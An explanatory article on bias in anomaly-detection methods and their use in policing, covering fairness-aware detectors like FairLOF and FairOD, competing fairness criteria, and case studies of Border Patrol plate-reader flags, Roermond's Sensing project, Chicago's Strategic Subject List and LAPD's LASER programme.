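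An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then rebuilds the record from them. Its outlier score is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version:

score(x) = ‖x − G(x)‖²

G stands for the compressing and rebuilding together. Training reduces the total error over all records, so improving the fit for 900 people counts nine times as much as the same improvement for 100. In the extreme case, a network can store nothing about individuals and has to give the same answer for everyone. In the two-group example, its best answer would be the pooled average, 0.3, which gives an average squared error of 1.1 in the large group and 8.3 in the small one. A larger network could learn both patterns, but its capacity is limited and goes to the majority's patterns first.

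Shekhar and colleagues simulated two groups and shrank one of them step by step. As that group got smaller, its outlier scores rose, and so did its flag rate relative to the other group.

Group size mattered less in photographs. Livanos and Davidson tested an autoencoder and a one-class detector, which trains a network to map all records close to a single point, on 63,233 pictures of well-known people with 111 descriptive tags. In over 70% of the 222 combinations of tag and detector, the flag rates for people with and without the tag differed by a factor of less than 1.2. Fewer than 2% of groups were flagged disproportionately in every test. The autoencoder flagged people with beards more than three times as often as others in one of two photograph collections, but hardly more often in the other.

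Of the four possible causes measured, poor compression correlated most strongly with unfairness, at no more than 0.57, and group size correlated least. The weak correlation with group size is consistent with the two-group example, because a small group stands out only if its features also differ from the majority's.

### Simulated groups with equal guilt

With real data, nobody can be sure whether a detector flags a group more often because of the method, errors in the records or real differences in wrongdoing. Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) avoided this problem in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* by simulating two groups, A and B, of 1,000 people each. The same share of each group, 5% or 10%, were true outliers. Each person had five features that indicated wrongdoing, five that were proxies for group membership and five that were irrelevant.

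They then distorted the data for group B by deleting up to 80% of its members, deleting up to 80% of its outliers only, making its measurements noisier, or giving up to 40% of its members some of A's proxy values, as if those people had hidden which group they belonged to. They tested LOF, an isolation forest, an autoencoder and FairOD, which Shekhar and colleagues designed to be fair. Each detector flagged as many people as there were true outliers.

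| Change to group B | LOF | Isolation forest | Autoencoder | FairOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer members | Flags B less | Flags B much more | Flags B more | Flags both about equally |
| Fewer outliers | Lower hit rate in B | Lower hit rate in B | Lower hit rate in B | Lower hit rate in B |
| Noisier measurements, when outliers are scattered | More false flags in B | Flags B too often | Unfair to B | Unfair to B |
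| Members resembling A | Eventually flags only B | Slightly unfair to B | Flags B more | More false flags in B |

Every detector was unfair under at least some of the changes, and none was best overall. The top row shows that minority groups are not always flagged more often. When B shrinks, its members lie further apart, and an isolation forest separates them easily. LOF compares each person with their nearest neighbours. In a sparse group, the true outliers stand out less from those neighbours, so LOF misses more of them and wrongly flags more people in A.

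Noise made little difference when the outliers formed their own cluster. Raising all of B's values on the incriminating features by the same amount made no difference, as long as the proxies separated the groups well.

Biased data are not the only cause, because groups can also differ naturally in ways that resemble the effects of biased data. Ding and colleagues mention a 2011 controversy over Google, Facebook and other companies that tried to block accounts with uncommon names, presuming they were fake. African first names vary a great deal, so such a rule could discriminate even if the data contained no errors. "Asian" and "Hispanic" each cover many distinct populations, and a detector may treat each small population as a cluster of outliers.

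They also proved that when two groups have the same size and base rate but one is more spread out, LOF tends to give higher scores to outliers in the denser group, while an isolation forest more easily singles out outliers in the sparser group. So the same accurate records can put either group at a disadvantage, depending on the detector.

These effects may not be the same size in real records. In the basic simulation, the groups' averages on each proxy were 15 standard deviations apart, so the proxies identified everyone's group almost perfectly. Few real features identify group that accurately, and even address does not.

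### FairLOF and FairOD

Deepak P and Abraham's repair, FairLOF, aims to make the mix of groups among the flagged people match the mix in the data. It leaves the LOF procedure as it is but corrects the distances:

corrected k-distance = k-distance × (1 − λ × W × D × V)

V is the share of the person's neighbours who belong to other groups, and D is the share of the whole dataset that belongs to the person's own group. W is larger when ordinary LOF flags too few members of the largest group. λ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. If ordinary LOF flags too many members of the largest group, the correction lengthens distances instead. A similar correction applies to the distances between pairs of people.

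If a group makes up 10% of the data and 80% of a member's neighbours come from outside it, a λ of 0.5 and a W of 1.15 would shorten that person's k-distance by about 5%. D prevents very large corrections for tiny groups, whose neighbours nearly all come from elsewhere, but it also gives the smallest corrections to the people most exposed to the problem. With the same λ and W, the correction for a group that makes up 1% of the data cannot exceed 0.6%.

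The tests of FairLOF used records of incomes, credit card customers, university staff and school pupils. On the income data, FairLOF replaced about 28 of the 500 people whom ordinary LOF had flagged, and the mismatch between the flagged people and the population by race, sex, nationality and marital status fell by 34%. Replacing about 56 people reduced it by 40%. The average reduction across the four datasets was about 30%, so most of the disparity remained. The new list had almost the same total LOF score as the old one. But no dataset recorded who the true outliers were, so the similar score shows only that FairLOF stays close to LOF, which may misidentify many outliers.

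FairLOF also requires each person's race or sex when it makes a decision. Shekhar and colleagues object that this treats people differently because of their group, which is unlawful in several important applications. They proposed five requirements for a fair detector.

| Requirement | Meaning | Can designers build it in without knowing who is guilty? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection effectiveness | The hit rate exceeds the base rate | Only indirectly, through well-chosen features |
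| Treatment parity | The decision does not use a person's group | Yes, by using the group only in training |
| Statistical parity | Each group has the same flag rate | Yes |
| Group fidelity | The detector catches the same share of true outliers in each group | No, so they use a substitute |
| Base rate preservation | Among the flagged people in each group, the share of true outliers equals the group's base rate | No |

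Their own detector, FairOD, is an autoencoder that aims for the first four. Training minimises

α × rebuilding error + (1 − α) × |correlation between score and group| + γ × ranking loss

FairOD's correlation term pushes the groups' flag rates together. Its ranking loss, a substitute for group fidelity, grows when FairOD changes the order in which an ordinary autoencoder ranks people within each group, especially near the top. The settings α and γ determine how much each part counts.

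Shekhar and colleagues ran FairOD on four real datasets (incomes, credit, tweets and online adverts) and two simulated ones, with the larger group four times the size of the smaller. On their measure of how equal the flag rates were, FairOD scored on average nine times as high as the ordinary autoencoder. It ranked true outliers about as well, and on some datasets slightly better, because it stopped flagging minority members by mistake. When they removed the ranking loss, flag rates stayed almost as equal, but the ranking within each group got worse.

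The small drop in accuracy is encouraging, but the ranking loss depends on the ordinary autoencoder ranking people correctly within each group. In the two-group example, a detector that scores people by their distance from the pooled average ranks the small group's members by how little they resemble the large group. A correction that keeps this order would equalise the flag rates but still flag the minority members who are least like the majority.

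### What happens to base rates among the flagged

Shekhar and colleagues gave up the fifth requirement because a useful detector with equal flag rates cannot meet it. Under statistical parity, the flagged people have the same mix of groups as the population. If group A is 80% of the population and B is 20%, then

overall hit rate = 0.8 × A's hit rate + 0.2 × B's hit rate

overall base rate = 0.8 × A's base rate + 0.2 × B's base rate

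If a detector is useful, the weighted total of the groups' hit rates is larger than the total of their base rates under the same weights. At least one group's hit rate must then be higher than its base rate, so judging that group by its flagged members will make it look more criminal than it is.

Flagging can distort the apparent rate of offending more for one group than for another. Suppose 1% of each group are offenders, 80% of the people flagged are from group A and 20% are from group B, and the overall hit rate is 5%. The hit rate could be 5% in both groups, or 6% in A and 1% in B, since 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5. In the second case, anyone who treated the flagged people as a representative sample would conclude that A's rate of offending was six times B's, though the two are equal. A later model trained on investigators' findings can learn the same error.

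If a detector doesn't have to flag every group at the same rate (statistical parity), it could beat the overall base rate while only matching the base rate within each group. To do so, it would have to flag a larger share of the group with the higher offending rate and choose people at random within each group, which is racial profiling.

### Should flag rates be equal?

The designers of both detectors defend statistical parity with luck egalitarianism, a family of theories in political philosophy that hold that people should not be worse off because of bad luck. They argue that nobody chooses their race, so the burden of being flagged should fall on each group in proportion to its size. Deepak P and Abraham consider the objection that some groups may commit more of certain crimes. They answer that parity deliberately disregards such differences, and that detectors with unequal flag rates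 may reinforce stereotypes.

The most common objection to requiring equal flag rates is that bad selection can meet the requirement when base rates differ. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, points out that a selector can make the rates match by arbitrarily choosing unqualified members of one group. For police, this would mean stopping innocent people to equalize stop rates.

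Random selection satisfies statistical parity, but it finds offenders no more often than chance. Shekhar and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a detector flags mostly true outliers in one group and random people in the other. The flag rates are equal, but innocent members of the second group are flagged much more often. They call this laziness, and FairOD includes the ranking loss to discourage it.

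Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, show how parity conflicts with another standard, equalised odds. This requires that each group have the same share of offenders caught, c, and the same share of innocent people wrongly flagged, w. With base rate b, a group's flag rate is

flag rate = c × b + w × (1 − b) = w + (c − w) × b

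so the gap between two groups is (c − w) times the difference in their base rates. It is zero only if the base rates are equal or if c equals w, which means that the detector flags the guilty no more often than the innocent. Their example is a bank that preselects 30% of mortgage applicants from each of two age groups. It picks 30% of those who would repay on time and 30% of those who wouldn't, and so meets both standards by doing no better than a lottery.

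In the same formula, c − w cannot exceed 1, so the gap in flag rates under equalised odds cannot exceed the gap in base rates. Differences in offending therefore cannot justify a wide gap in flag rates, such as 1% and 50%, when offenders are rare, as in the motorway example. These differences matter more when the offence is common, or when the detector makes so few mistakes that offenders are a large share of the people it flags.

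Ding and colleagues think it may be appropriate to penalise groups at different rates when there is evidence that their base rates differ. They suggest comparing the ratio of flag rates with the ratio of base rates. They raise the possibility that some groups offend more, but give no data. Such data are difficult for police to find, since arrests and stops depend on where officers look. Bargh and colleagues note that statistical parity requires no record of who is guilty, which helps explain why many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. They still recommend checking for unequal base rates before relying on it.

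The parole study describes another alternative, equality of opportunity, which requires only that c be the same in each group. This suits jobs and loans, where selection is a benefit and qualified people are harmed by being overlooked. For police stops, it does not account for the harm to innocent people who are flagged. In the two-group example nobody is guilty, so a detector that flags 50% of one group and 1% of the other does not violate equality of opportunity.

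Ding and colleagues define fairness as giving people with the same incriminating features the same chance of being flagged, regardless of their group, proxies for it or irrelevant features. This definition comes closest to what reasonable suspicion requires of an officer, but someone has to decide which features are incriminating. That decision is hard, as the boxes on New York's stop form show.

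When offenders are rare, nearly everyone flagged is innocent, so equal flag rates and equal rates of false flags are almost the same standard. The choice between them therefore matters less than it seems from the argument.

### Newer methods and police data

Recent work has mostly produced more corrections. *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups* (2024) reports that when one group is much larger than a protected group, most existing methods wrongly label most normal members of the smaller group as anomalies. It proposes a method that corrects for the imbalance. Its example uses images of handwritten digits. In *Fairness-aware Anomaly Detection via Fair Projection*, Xiao, Tang and Fan (2025) train a model to map every group's records onto one common distribution before looking for outliers. In the two-group example, this would give both groups the same average, removing the gap but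 also any real difference that the feature carried. *Enhancing Fairness in Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection Through Disentanglement* (2025) extends fairness corrections to networks of connected people or accounts, and is intended for detecting financial fraud and fake news.

*Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection* (2025) comes closer to policing. It includes a small demonstration on the records behind COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The demonstration treats reoffending as the anomaly and compares people under 25 with older people, so it gives no evidence about race.

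Nobody appears to have tested a fair outlier detector on police stops. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists five fairness studies that used New York's stop records. All five concern classification, which learns from labelled outcomes, or the evaluation of fairness.

Flag rates by race would be easy to compare, because they require no information about guilt. A researcher could run LOF, an isolation forest and an autoencoder on the public stop forms. Hit rates would be harder to interpret, because the forms cover only people whom an officer had already picked out. The detector would find the unusual cases among them, without data on the ordinary pedestrians who should define what is normal.

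## Who is stopped when software looks for unusual travel or spending?

The US Border Patrol, part of the federal agency Customs and Border Protection (CBP), flags drivers whose journeys look unusual. Its programme reaches far inland and is the clearest known use of anomaly detection to choose whom to stop. Tau and Burke (2025) reconstructed how it works in an Associated Press article, *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns*, using interviews with eight former officials and thousands of pages of court and government records.

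### From a licence plate to a traffic stop

Roadside cameras photograph passing vehicles, and software reads each plate and stores the number with the location. Over time, these records show where a vehicle usually goes, which the agency calls a "pattern of life". An algorithm flags vehicles by their origin, destination and route.

Agents review the flags and sometimes pass one to local police, who look for a traffic violation that would justify a stop. Officers have cited speeding, failure to signal, tinted windows and an air freshener blocking the view. They then question the driver about the journey without revealing the tip. Police call these whisper stops, intel stops or wall stops, the last because they wall off the real reason for the stop.

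The Border Patrol started the programme around 2015 to fight smuggling and illegal crossings, and it has grown since 2020. One camera in the Phoenix area was more than 120 miles from Mexico, and another, near the Michigan–Indiana border, covers traffic heading for Chicago. Many of the cameras are hidden in traffic barrels. The Border Patrol can also use plate readers run by the Drug Enforcement Administration, and for a time it had access to at least 1,600 more plate readers, in 22 states, through the private company Flock Safety.

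Outsiders know only part of what the agency treats as unusual. Its criteria have included driving on back roads, using a rental car and making short trips to the border region. Tau and Burke could not find out how the algorithm defines a quick turnaround or an odd route. One former official compared it to a more sophisticated version of the hunches agents used to form in the field. The system therefore seems to combine outlier detection with rules that agents wrote from experience.

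It is also unclear what the software compares each vehicle with. If a woman in San Antonio visits her parents in the border city of Laredo every other weekend, her trips are unusual among San Antonio drivers but normal for her. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Maine takes "pattern of life" to mean that the agency looks for departures from a person's own routine. But former officials also described a search for "abnormal" routes and for drivers who avoid checkpoints, which suggests a comparison with other traffic.

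### Two drivers in Texas

In 2022 Alek Schott, who sells oilfield supplies, drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs in south Texas. He spent the night at a hotel about 80 miles from the Mexican border, met a female colleague there in the morning and went with her to a business meeting. Federal agents knew all of this, and at their request sheriff's deputies in Bexar County, which includes San Antonio, pulled him over, held him for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing.

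Joel Babb, the deputy who stopped Schott, said that Schott had drifted over a lane line. Dashcam footage showed that he had not, and Babb later admitted this, according to the ACLU article *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns* (Stanley, 2026). In a deposition, Babb said that under the Texas traffic code "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for."

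Babb had received the tip through a WhatsApp group called Northwest Highway, according to court records described in Reason's *Mass Surveillance Is Powering a New Era of Pretextual Traffic Stops* (2025). Tau and Burke say Border Patrol agents sent it, while Stanley says it came from a federal fusion centre, an office where agencies pool intelligence. In more than 70 pages of the group's messages from June and July 2025, agents and deputies traded tips based on little more than a quick trip to the border region and back. They could also tell whether a car was a rental and whether the driver worked for a ride-hailing service.

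Schott sued, and on September 28, 2026 a federal jury found the county liable, according to *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff's Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026) from the Institute for Justice, the law firm that represented him.

Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo worked for a small company that carries furniture, clothing and other belongings to families in Mexico. In February 2025 he was driving a pickup and trailer from South Carolina to the border city of Brownsville with packages from immigrant communities. A police officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped him for driving 50 mph in a 45 mph zone. The Border Patrol had requested the stop and told police that the truck could contain contraband.

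The officer used plate-reader data to question Gutierrez Lugo about his route, and Gutierrez Lugo agreed to a search. The officer and Border Patrol agents found no contraband, but they found thousands of dollars in cash, and the officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering and organised crime. Gutierrez Lugo's supervisor explained that the customers, in local Latino communities, usually paid in cash. Prosecutors brought no charges and eventually dropped their attempt to keep the money, truck and trailer. The company's owner estimates that he spent $20,000 on legal fees.

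Both men had made the journeys the agents described, so the data were accurate. The mistake was inferring a crime from an unusual journey. Police found no contraband in Gutierrez Lugo's case, but they remained suspicious because they treated the cash as another sign of crime.

### Does the programme find smugglers?

Three people with direct experience gave very different accounts of how often these stops succeed.

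| Who | What he said |
|---|---|
| Former agent who worked on the programme in California | It found contraband 85% of the time, once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious |
| Former official in another Border Patrol sector | He knew of no successful seizure based solely on plate patterns |
| Joel Babb, after finding nothing in Schott's car | "Nine times out of 10, this is what happens" |

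All three could be telling the truth. The 85% may cover only the flags that an experienced agent thought worth pursuing, and he may have had other information about those vehicles. The official in the other sector was talking about seizures in which plate patterns were the only evidence. Schott's lawyers took Babb's remark to mean that most of the department's searches find nothing, but Babb may not have meant it as an exact figure. It also describes one sheriff's department at most.

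The two figures would require very different levels of accuracy from software working alone. Suppose, as in the earlier motorway example, that one car in 1,000 carries contraband and the detector catches 90% of those cars. For a hit rate of 85%, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent car in 6,300, compared with about one in 120 for a hit rate of 10%. Routes alone seem unlikely to distinguish smugglers from other drivers accurately enough to reach 85%, so if that figure is right, the agent's own judgement or other intelligence probably contributed much of the accuracy.

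Court files can't show how often these stops succeed. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the agency had proposed dropping charges rather than reveal details of its hidden cameras, so some successful stops may never have led to a conviction. Failed stops are even harder to find in court files, because they rarely come before a judge.

CBP says plate readers help it identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that their use is "governed by a stringent, multi-layered policy framework" as well as by federal law and the Constitution. It also notes that the Border Patrol may legally operate anywhere in the United States. It declines to discuss specific operations, citing national security, and its defence does not address how often a flag is right.

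Markey (2025), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to CBP's commissioner to ask for the results of any accuracy tests. He also asked how many times agents had flagged people for suspicious behaviour, how often those flags led to stops or arrests, and how many later proved wrong. CBP does not appear to have published any of these figures. Tau and Burke (2025) note in *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* that the programme has run under presidents of both parties.

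### Flags based on spending

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media revealed that the Border Patrol also has units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. According to its article *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits*, the teams analyse financial activity and other data and pass the results to local police, who stop people not suspected of any specific crime.

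Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* describes one such stop from the investigation. In May, Kyle Olson was driving across Montana when a Border Patrol analyst told the state's highway patrol that Olson's finances showed patterns "commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity." The analyst had also reviewed Olson's arrests and criminal history. A sergeant stopped him, officially because something was obstructing his licence plate. Officers had his blood tested and charged him with driving under the influence. Authorities later charged him with possessing marijuana, found in the vehicle, with intent to distribute.

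This stop was a hit in the sense that officers found drugs, unlike the stops of Schott and Gutierrez Lugo. But a hit rate can't be estimated from one stop, and Olson's record may have contributed as much to the flag as his spending. The analyst's wording also suggests that he was matching Olson to a known pattern of drug dealing, which is closer to profiling than to outlier detection.

404 Media found teams in the Spokane sector, on the Canadian border, and the Laredo sector, on the Mexican border. CBP, which has 20 sectors, declined to say whether others have teams. It also would not say which financial activity it monitors or whether it gets warrants for the information.

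### Alerts from a private company

Local police can buy similar tools. In February 2025, Flock Safety, one of the largest suppliers of plate readers, announced Multi-State Insights, which alerts police when "suspect vehicles have been detected in multiple states", according to the company's press release. Flock also sells searches for vehicles that often appear together and for vehicles that appear in several places.

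Stanley (2025), in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, argues that these tools create suspicion where there was none, whereas police previously used plate readers to investigate vehicles they already suspected. The press release is ambiguous, because a "suspect vehicle" could be one that police were already looking for. Stanley acknowledges that outsiders know nothing about the algorithm's logic, its training data or how often it makes mistakes. The ACLU of Maine reports that two other suppliers, Vigilant and Rekor, also advertise that they can flag suspicious travel.

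The figures in the public debate do not measure how well pattern alerts work. *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law* (Greenwood, 2026) reports Flock's claim that its technology supported more than a million criminal investigations and incidents in 2025. That number includes ordinary uses, such as tracing a stolen car. The ACLU says that less than 1% of the vehicles scanned by plate readers have any link to wrongdoing. This is closer to a base rate than a hit rate, because it covers everyone who drives past a camera.

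In October 2026 the ACLU published a driver's account of what appears to have been a pattern-based stop. Grace Knowles, a woman in her twenties from northern Virginia, had taken a road trip through Oregon, Texas and Louisiana in September 2025. She said that as she drove from New Orleans to Florida, an officer stopped her for spending too long in the left lane and asked for proof of where she had been. After she showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum, he relaxed, told her he was with the FBI and said a scan of her plate had shown "suspicious travel patterns". He then showed her a map of where cameras had photographed her car.

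The officer also told Knowles he had thought she was lying about New Orleans because the system had no readings of her car there. Cameras do not cover every road, so a gap in the readings is weak evidence that a driver is lying. Gaps can also cause outlier detection to flag an ordinary route as unusual.

Knowles's account is the only evidence about this stop, and she did not learn which software the officer had used. Stanley thinks it may have been part of the Border Patrol's programme. Records do not always show whether software prompted a stop. Reason's *Was It a Coincidental Traffic Stop or AI Powered Surveillance* (2026) describes a stop by the sheriff's office in Seward County, Nebraska, where the driver was convinced that AI had triggered it. A lawyer who reviewed the plate-reader records said they were consistent with an officer looking up the car himself, or with an alert from a list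 of wanted vehicles. The lawyer could not tell whether predictive software had been involved.

### Nationality in the score: Roermond

Amnesty International's *We Sense Trouble* (2020) gives the best account of how nationality can enter a vehicle score. It examines the Sensing project in Roermond, a Dutch city of about 42,000 people on the German border, where an outlet shopping centre attracts eight million visitors a year. Dutch police ran the project from January 2019 to October 2020 to catch pickpockets and shoplifters before they reached the shops. The report draws on documents, news reports and an interview with two senior police officers. Amnesty campaigns against such systems, but much of its evidence comes from the police.

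Cameras in and around the city recorded each car's plate, make, model, colour and route. The software added up points for features that matched a profile and flagged cars whose total passed a threshold:

score = Σ (points for each feature that the car has)

The police kept the points secret. The features probably included:

- a Romanian or German licence plate
- a small white German rental car, three to five years old
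- a route from Germany towards the shopping centre
- more than one person in the car
- a previous link to crime in police databases

In September 2018 the police said a Romanian plate would add points. By November 2019 they believed Eastern European thieves mostly drove cars with German plates, and in August 2020 they were considering dropping the rule on plates.

This was a profile rather than outlier detection, because a car from Germany with several people in it is an ordinary sight outside a shopping centre near the German border. The police doubted that counting passengers was useful, since most visitors arrived with others. They recorded 310 to 449 suspects a year at the centre, or one for every 18,000 to 26,000 visits. Even if there were ten times as many thieves as recorded suspects, a profile this general would mostly flag innocent shoppers.

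The project targeted what the police called "mobile banditry", a term that excluded crimes by Dutch nationals. About 60% of the recorded suspects were Dutch and only about 22% had an Eastern European nationality, so even a score that identified mobile banditry perfectly would have missed most of the suspects.

The project also created a feedback loop for individual cars. Suppose that a German plate, a route from Germany and having passengers are worth one point each, and the threshold is three. The software flags a German family on a shopping trip, officers check them and find nothing, and the check goes into police records as a link to mobile banditry, worth another point. When one of the parents drives back alone the next month, the car has no points for passengers but still scores three. (The points are invented, but Amnesty describes this loop in the project's design.)

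A police spokeswoman told the Taipei Times (2021) that the project covered more than pickpocketing and was not predictive, because a person always checked the data. Officers did decide whether to respond to a flag, and often didn't because nobody was available. But Amnesty says that before stopping a car, officers judged whether the people in it looked like their idea of a mobile bandit. A check like that can add ethnic bias instead of removing it.

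The police admitted that the project's design did not let them properly measure whether it prevented theft. When they assessed a stop, they counted it as a success if the car then left Roermond, assuming they had deterred a thief, so an innocent driver passing through would also have counted.

### What is known about race and nationality

No published figures show the race or nationality of the people these systems flagged, so it is not publicly known whether the Border Patrol's software flags Hispanic drivers more often than others. Even a full reply to Markey's letter would not settle this, because he did not ask for a breakdown by race. In Roermond, the police kept poor records of the stops, and Dutch police do not record suspects' ethnicity. The rule on Romanian plates shows that a marker of nationality could raise a car's score, but not how many Romanians the police stopped.

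Several of the features could act as proxies, however.

| Feature | Why police may find it suspicious | Who else may have it |
|---|---|---|
| Short trip to the border region | Smugglers may be collecting a load | People with family or work in border towns, which in Texas are mostly Hispanic |
| Long drive from an immigrant community to the border | It may carry drug money south | Couriers taking goods and remittances to families in Mexico |
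| Large amounts of cash | It may be the proceeds of crime | Communities that usually pay in cash, such as Gutierrez Lugo's customers |
| Previous arrests | The person may offend again | Residents of neighbourhoods where police make many stops |

Software that flags unusual travel could flag one group of drivers far more often than another. Suppose 80,000 drivers belong to group A and 20,000 to group B, and members of B are more likely to have relatives near the border. In a given month, 2% of A and 10% of B make an overnight trip there. Software that flagged every such trip would flag 1,600 drivers from A and 2,000 from B. Group B would make up 20% of the drivers and 56% of those flagged, even if both groups smuggled at the same rate. Comparing each car's trips with its own past trips would narrow the gap, because regular visitors would no longer stand out.

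Spending data could work similarly. Nobody outside the agency knows whether the Targeting Teams treat frequent transfers to Mexico as a warning sign, but if they do, they will flag many people who are only supporting their families.

The known cases cannot show who the software typically flags. Stanley also describes a Wisconsin man whom police targeted because he often drove to Michigan, where marijuana is legal, and a Californian grandmother whom border officers questioned about her visits to casinos. Laperruque (2026) points out in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* that the real reasons for such stops emerged only because drivers asked questions or went to court. People who can afford a lawsuit, or who feel safe questioning an officer, are unlikely to be typical of everyone the software flags.

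Ordinary stop records would not help much either, because these stops look like any other traffic stop. Babb testified that he typically wrote "subsequent to prior knowledge" in his reports to indicate that another agency had sent a tip. Even a researcher with every stop report in the county, including each driver's race, could not tell which drivers the software had flagged unless other officers used a similar phrase.

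## Who ended up on police lists of high-risk individuals?

Nobody outside the Border Patrol knows which groups its software flags most, but auditors and researchers have examined three police lists of named people, in Chicago, Los Angeles and London. These lists relied on a score for each person rather than outlier detection, but officers could still use the scores to choose whom to approach on the street.

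### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

On March 26, 2013, the Chicago Police Department sent its district commanders a list of 426 people at high risk of gun violence. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology had built the model used to make the list, drawing on studies which found that people connected to murder victims are more likely to be murdered themselves. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated this pilot for RAND in *Predictions put into practice*.

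The first model tried to predict who would be murdered, and it had only two inputs:

- first-degree links, meaning people whom police had arrested together with the person and who were later murdered
- second-degree links, meaning later murder victims whom police had arrested together with one of the person's fellow arrestees

The model counted links from the previous five years and gave recent ones more weight. The score expressed a person's risk as a multiple of the general public's, and each extra link raised it by more than the one before. Some people's scores came out in the thousands. The researchers did not trust results that high, so they capped the score at 500.

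Every link required a joint arrest, so the score depended partly on what the police had done. Suppose one person is murdered in each of two groups of five friends. If police had once arrested the whole first group together for trespassing, its four survivors would each have a first-degree link to the victim. The survivors in the second group would have no links if police had never arrested anyone in it.

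Of the people on the list, 96% were male and 77% were black. Black people also made up 78% of the 17,754 other arrestees who had at least one link to a murder victim, so the final selection did not add to the racial disparity already present among people with links.

Commanders got little guidance on what to do with the names. In ten of the 22 districts, officers were to approach people on the list if they noticed them. In seven, officers went looking for them at home or elsewhere, and the other five did both.

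Headquarters staff had left some high-scoring people off the list, which gave Saunders and colleagues a comparison group. They weighted the unlisted arrestees to resemble the listed people in age, race, arrest history, past police contact and links to murder victims, and followed both groups for a year.

| Outcome within a year | Listed people, compared with similar unlisted people |
|---|---|
| Murdered or shot | No significant difference |
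| At least one contact card, which records an encounter with police | About 50% more likely |
| Arrested for any offence | No significant difference |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.9 times as likely |

The list increased police contact with people who already had a lot of it, averaging 41 contact cards each. It did not make them safer. Murders across the city were already falling before the list came out, and the list didn't speed up the decline.

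The last row is based on nine arrests in the listed group and five in the matched group, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The department attributed the effect to officers looking through the list for suspects after a shooting. If so, the list may have helped solve crimes, but this use also made its predictions look better, because an arrest for a shooting counts as evidence that the person was rightly listed.

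### From 426 names to 399,412

By the time RAND published its results, the department was using the fifth version of the model. This gave scores from 0 to 500 and predicted who would shoot someone or be shot in the next 18 months. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists its inputs:

- how often someone had shot the person
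- how often the person had been the victim of an aggravated assault or battery
- arrests for violence, illegal weapons and drugs
- gang affiliation
- age at the latest arrest, with younger people scoring higher
- whether the person's involvement in crime was rising or falling

The sixth version dropped drug arrests and gang affiliation. A press analysis in the AI Incident Database suggests that gang affiliation may have predicted little because it applied to nearly 65,000 people.

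The department scored everyone it had arrested in the previous four years, even if the only arrest was for a non-violent misdemeanour. In July 2018, 399,412 people had a score. People who had survived a shooting but had never been arrested had no score. The racial make-up of the people with scores matched that of arrests in Chicago, so this version also reproduced the racial disparity in arrest records.

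An arrest could raise the score even if prosecutors dropped the charges or a court acquitted the person. A high score could lead to a "custom notification", in which the department contacted people at risk and offered them social services. Under a department order, people who had received one could face harsher charges the next time police arrested them, so an arrest without a conviction could contribute to a heavier charge later.

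Officers could also misread the scores. One district commander estimated that 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but department records identified 16% as gang members. All sworn officers could look up the scores, and from March 2015 officers mentioned them in arrest reports. Nobody updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019.

The department ended the programme on November 1, 2019. Neither it nor RAND had evaluated versions two to five.

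### How Los Angeles gave points for stops

The Los Angeles Police Department began Operation LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration) in its Newton area in 2011 and had extended it to 16 of its 21 areas by 2018. Its designers compared removing violent offenders from a neighbourhood to laser surgery. One part of the programme sent patrols to places with a lot of gun crime, and the other, the Chronic Offender Program, listed people considered high-risk.

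The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) gives the scoring rule. From 2017 it was

points = 5 × G + 5 × P + 5 × V + 5 × W + C

G is 1 for a gang member and P is 1 for someone on parole or probation; otherwise they are 0. V is the number of arrests for violent crime in the past two years, W the number of incidents involving a gun, and C the number of "quality police contacts". Each area listed the 12 people with the most points, plus five to ten as back-ups. Areas had to fill the list even when there was little violence, much as some outlier detectors always return a fixed number of records.

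Analysts made a bulletin for each listed person, with a photograph, address and vehicles. The approved text warned that the person was "not wanted at this time" and that the bulletin alone did not justify a stop. But the department's protocol said officers could stop listed people, interview them and let them go, and that "in many situations" such stops should be legal. One area's bulletins simply advised officers to stop the person, and later ones advised them to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so".

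The stops could then raise the score, because C counted earlier contacts with police. Suppose A and B are both gang members on probation with one recent arrest for violence, so each has 15 points. Officers have recorded two quality contacts with A and four with B, which brings A to 17 points and B to 19. If the list requires 18 points, only B is on it.

Officers now stop B once a month, and each stop counts as a quality contact. After two years the arrest and the original contacts are too old to count, but B has 24 points from the stops and 10 for gang membership and probation. His total has risen to 34 without any new offence, and the stops are worth almost as much as five arrests for violence. A, who started with the same record, is down to 10 points.

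This feedback loop depends on which stops count. The protocol did not define a quality contact, but staff told the auditors it meant an interview card that mentioned a gun in the underlying incident. If only one in four of B's stops met that definition, they would be worth 6 points after two years. His total would be 16, and he would drop off the list.

The audit found several people with between 20 and 45 contact points, but most had fewer than five. Only 255 of the 637 people in the database had a breakdown of their points. About 14% of the 2,250 updates in the database described a traffic or pedestrian stop, and the auditors usually could not tell whether the list had prompted it. When officers went looking for listed people, they did not find them about 70% of the time. The feedback loop could have kept a few people on the list, but it probably was not the reason most people were on it.

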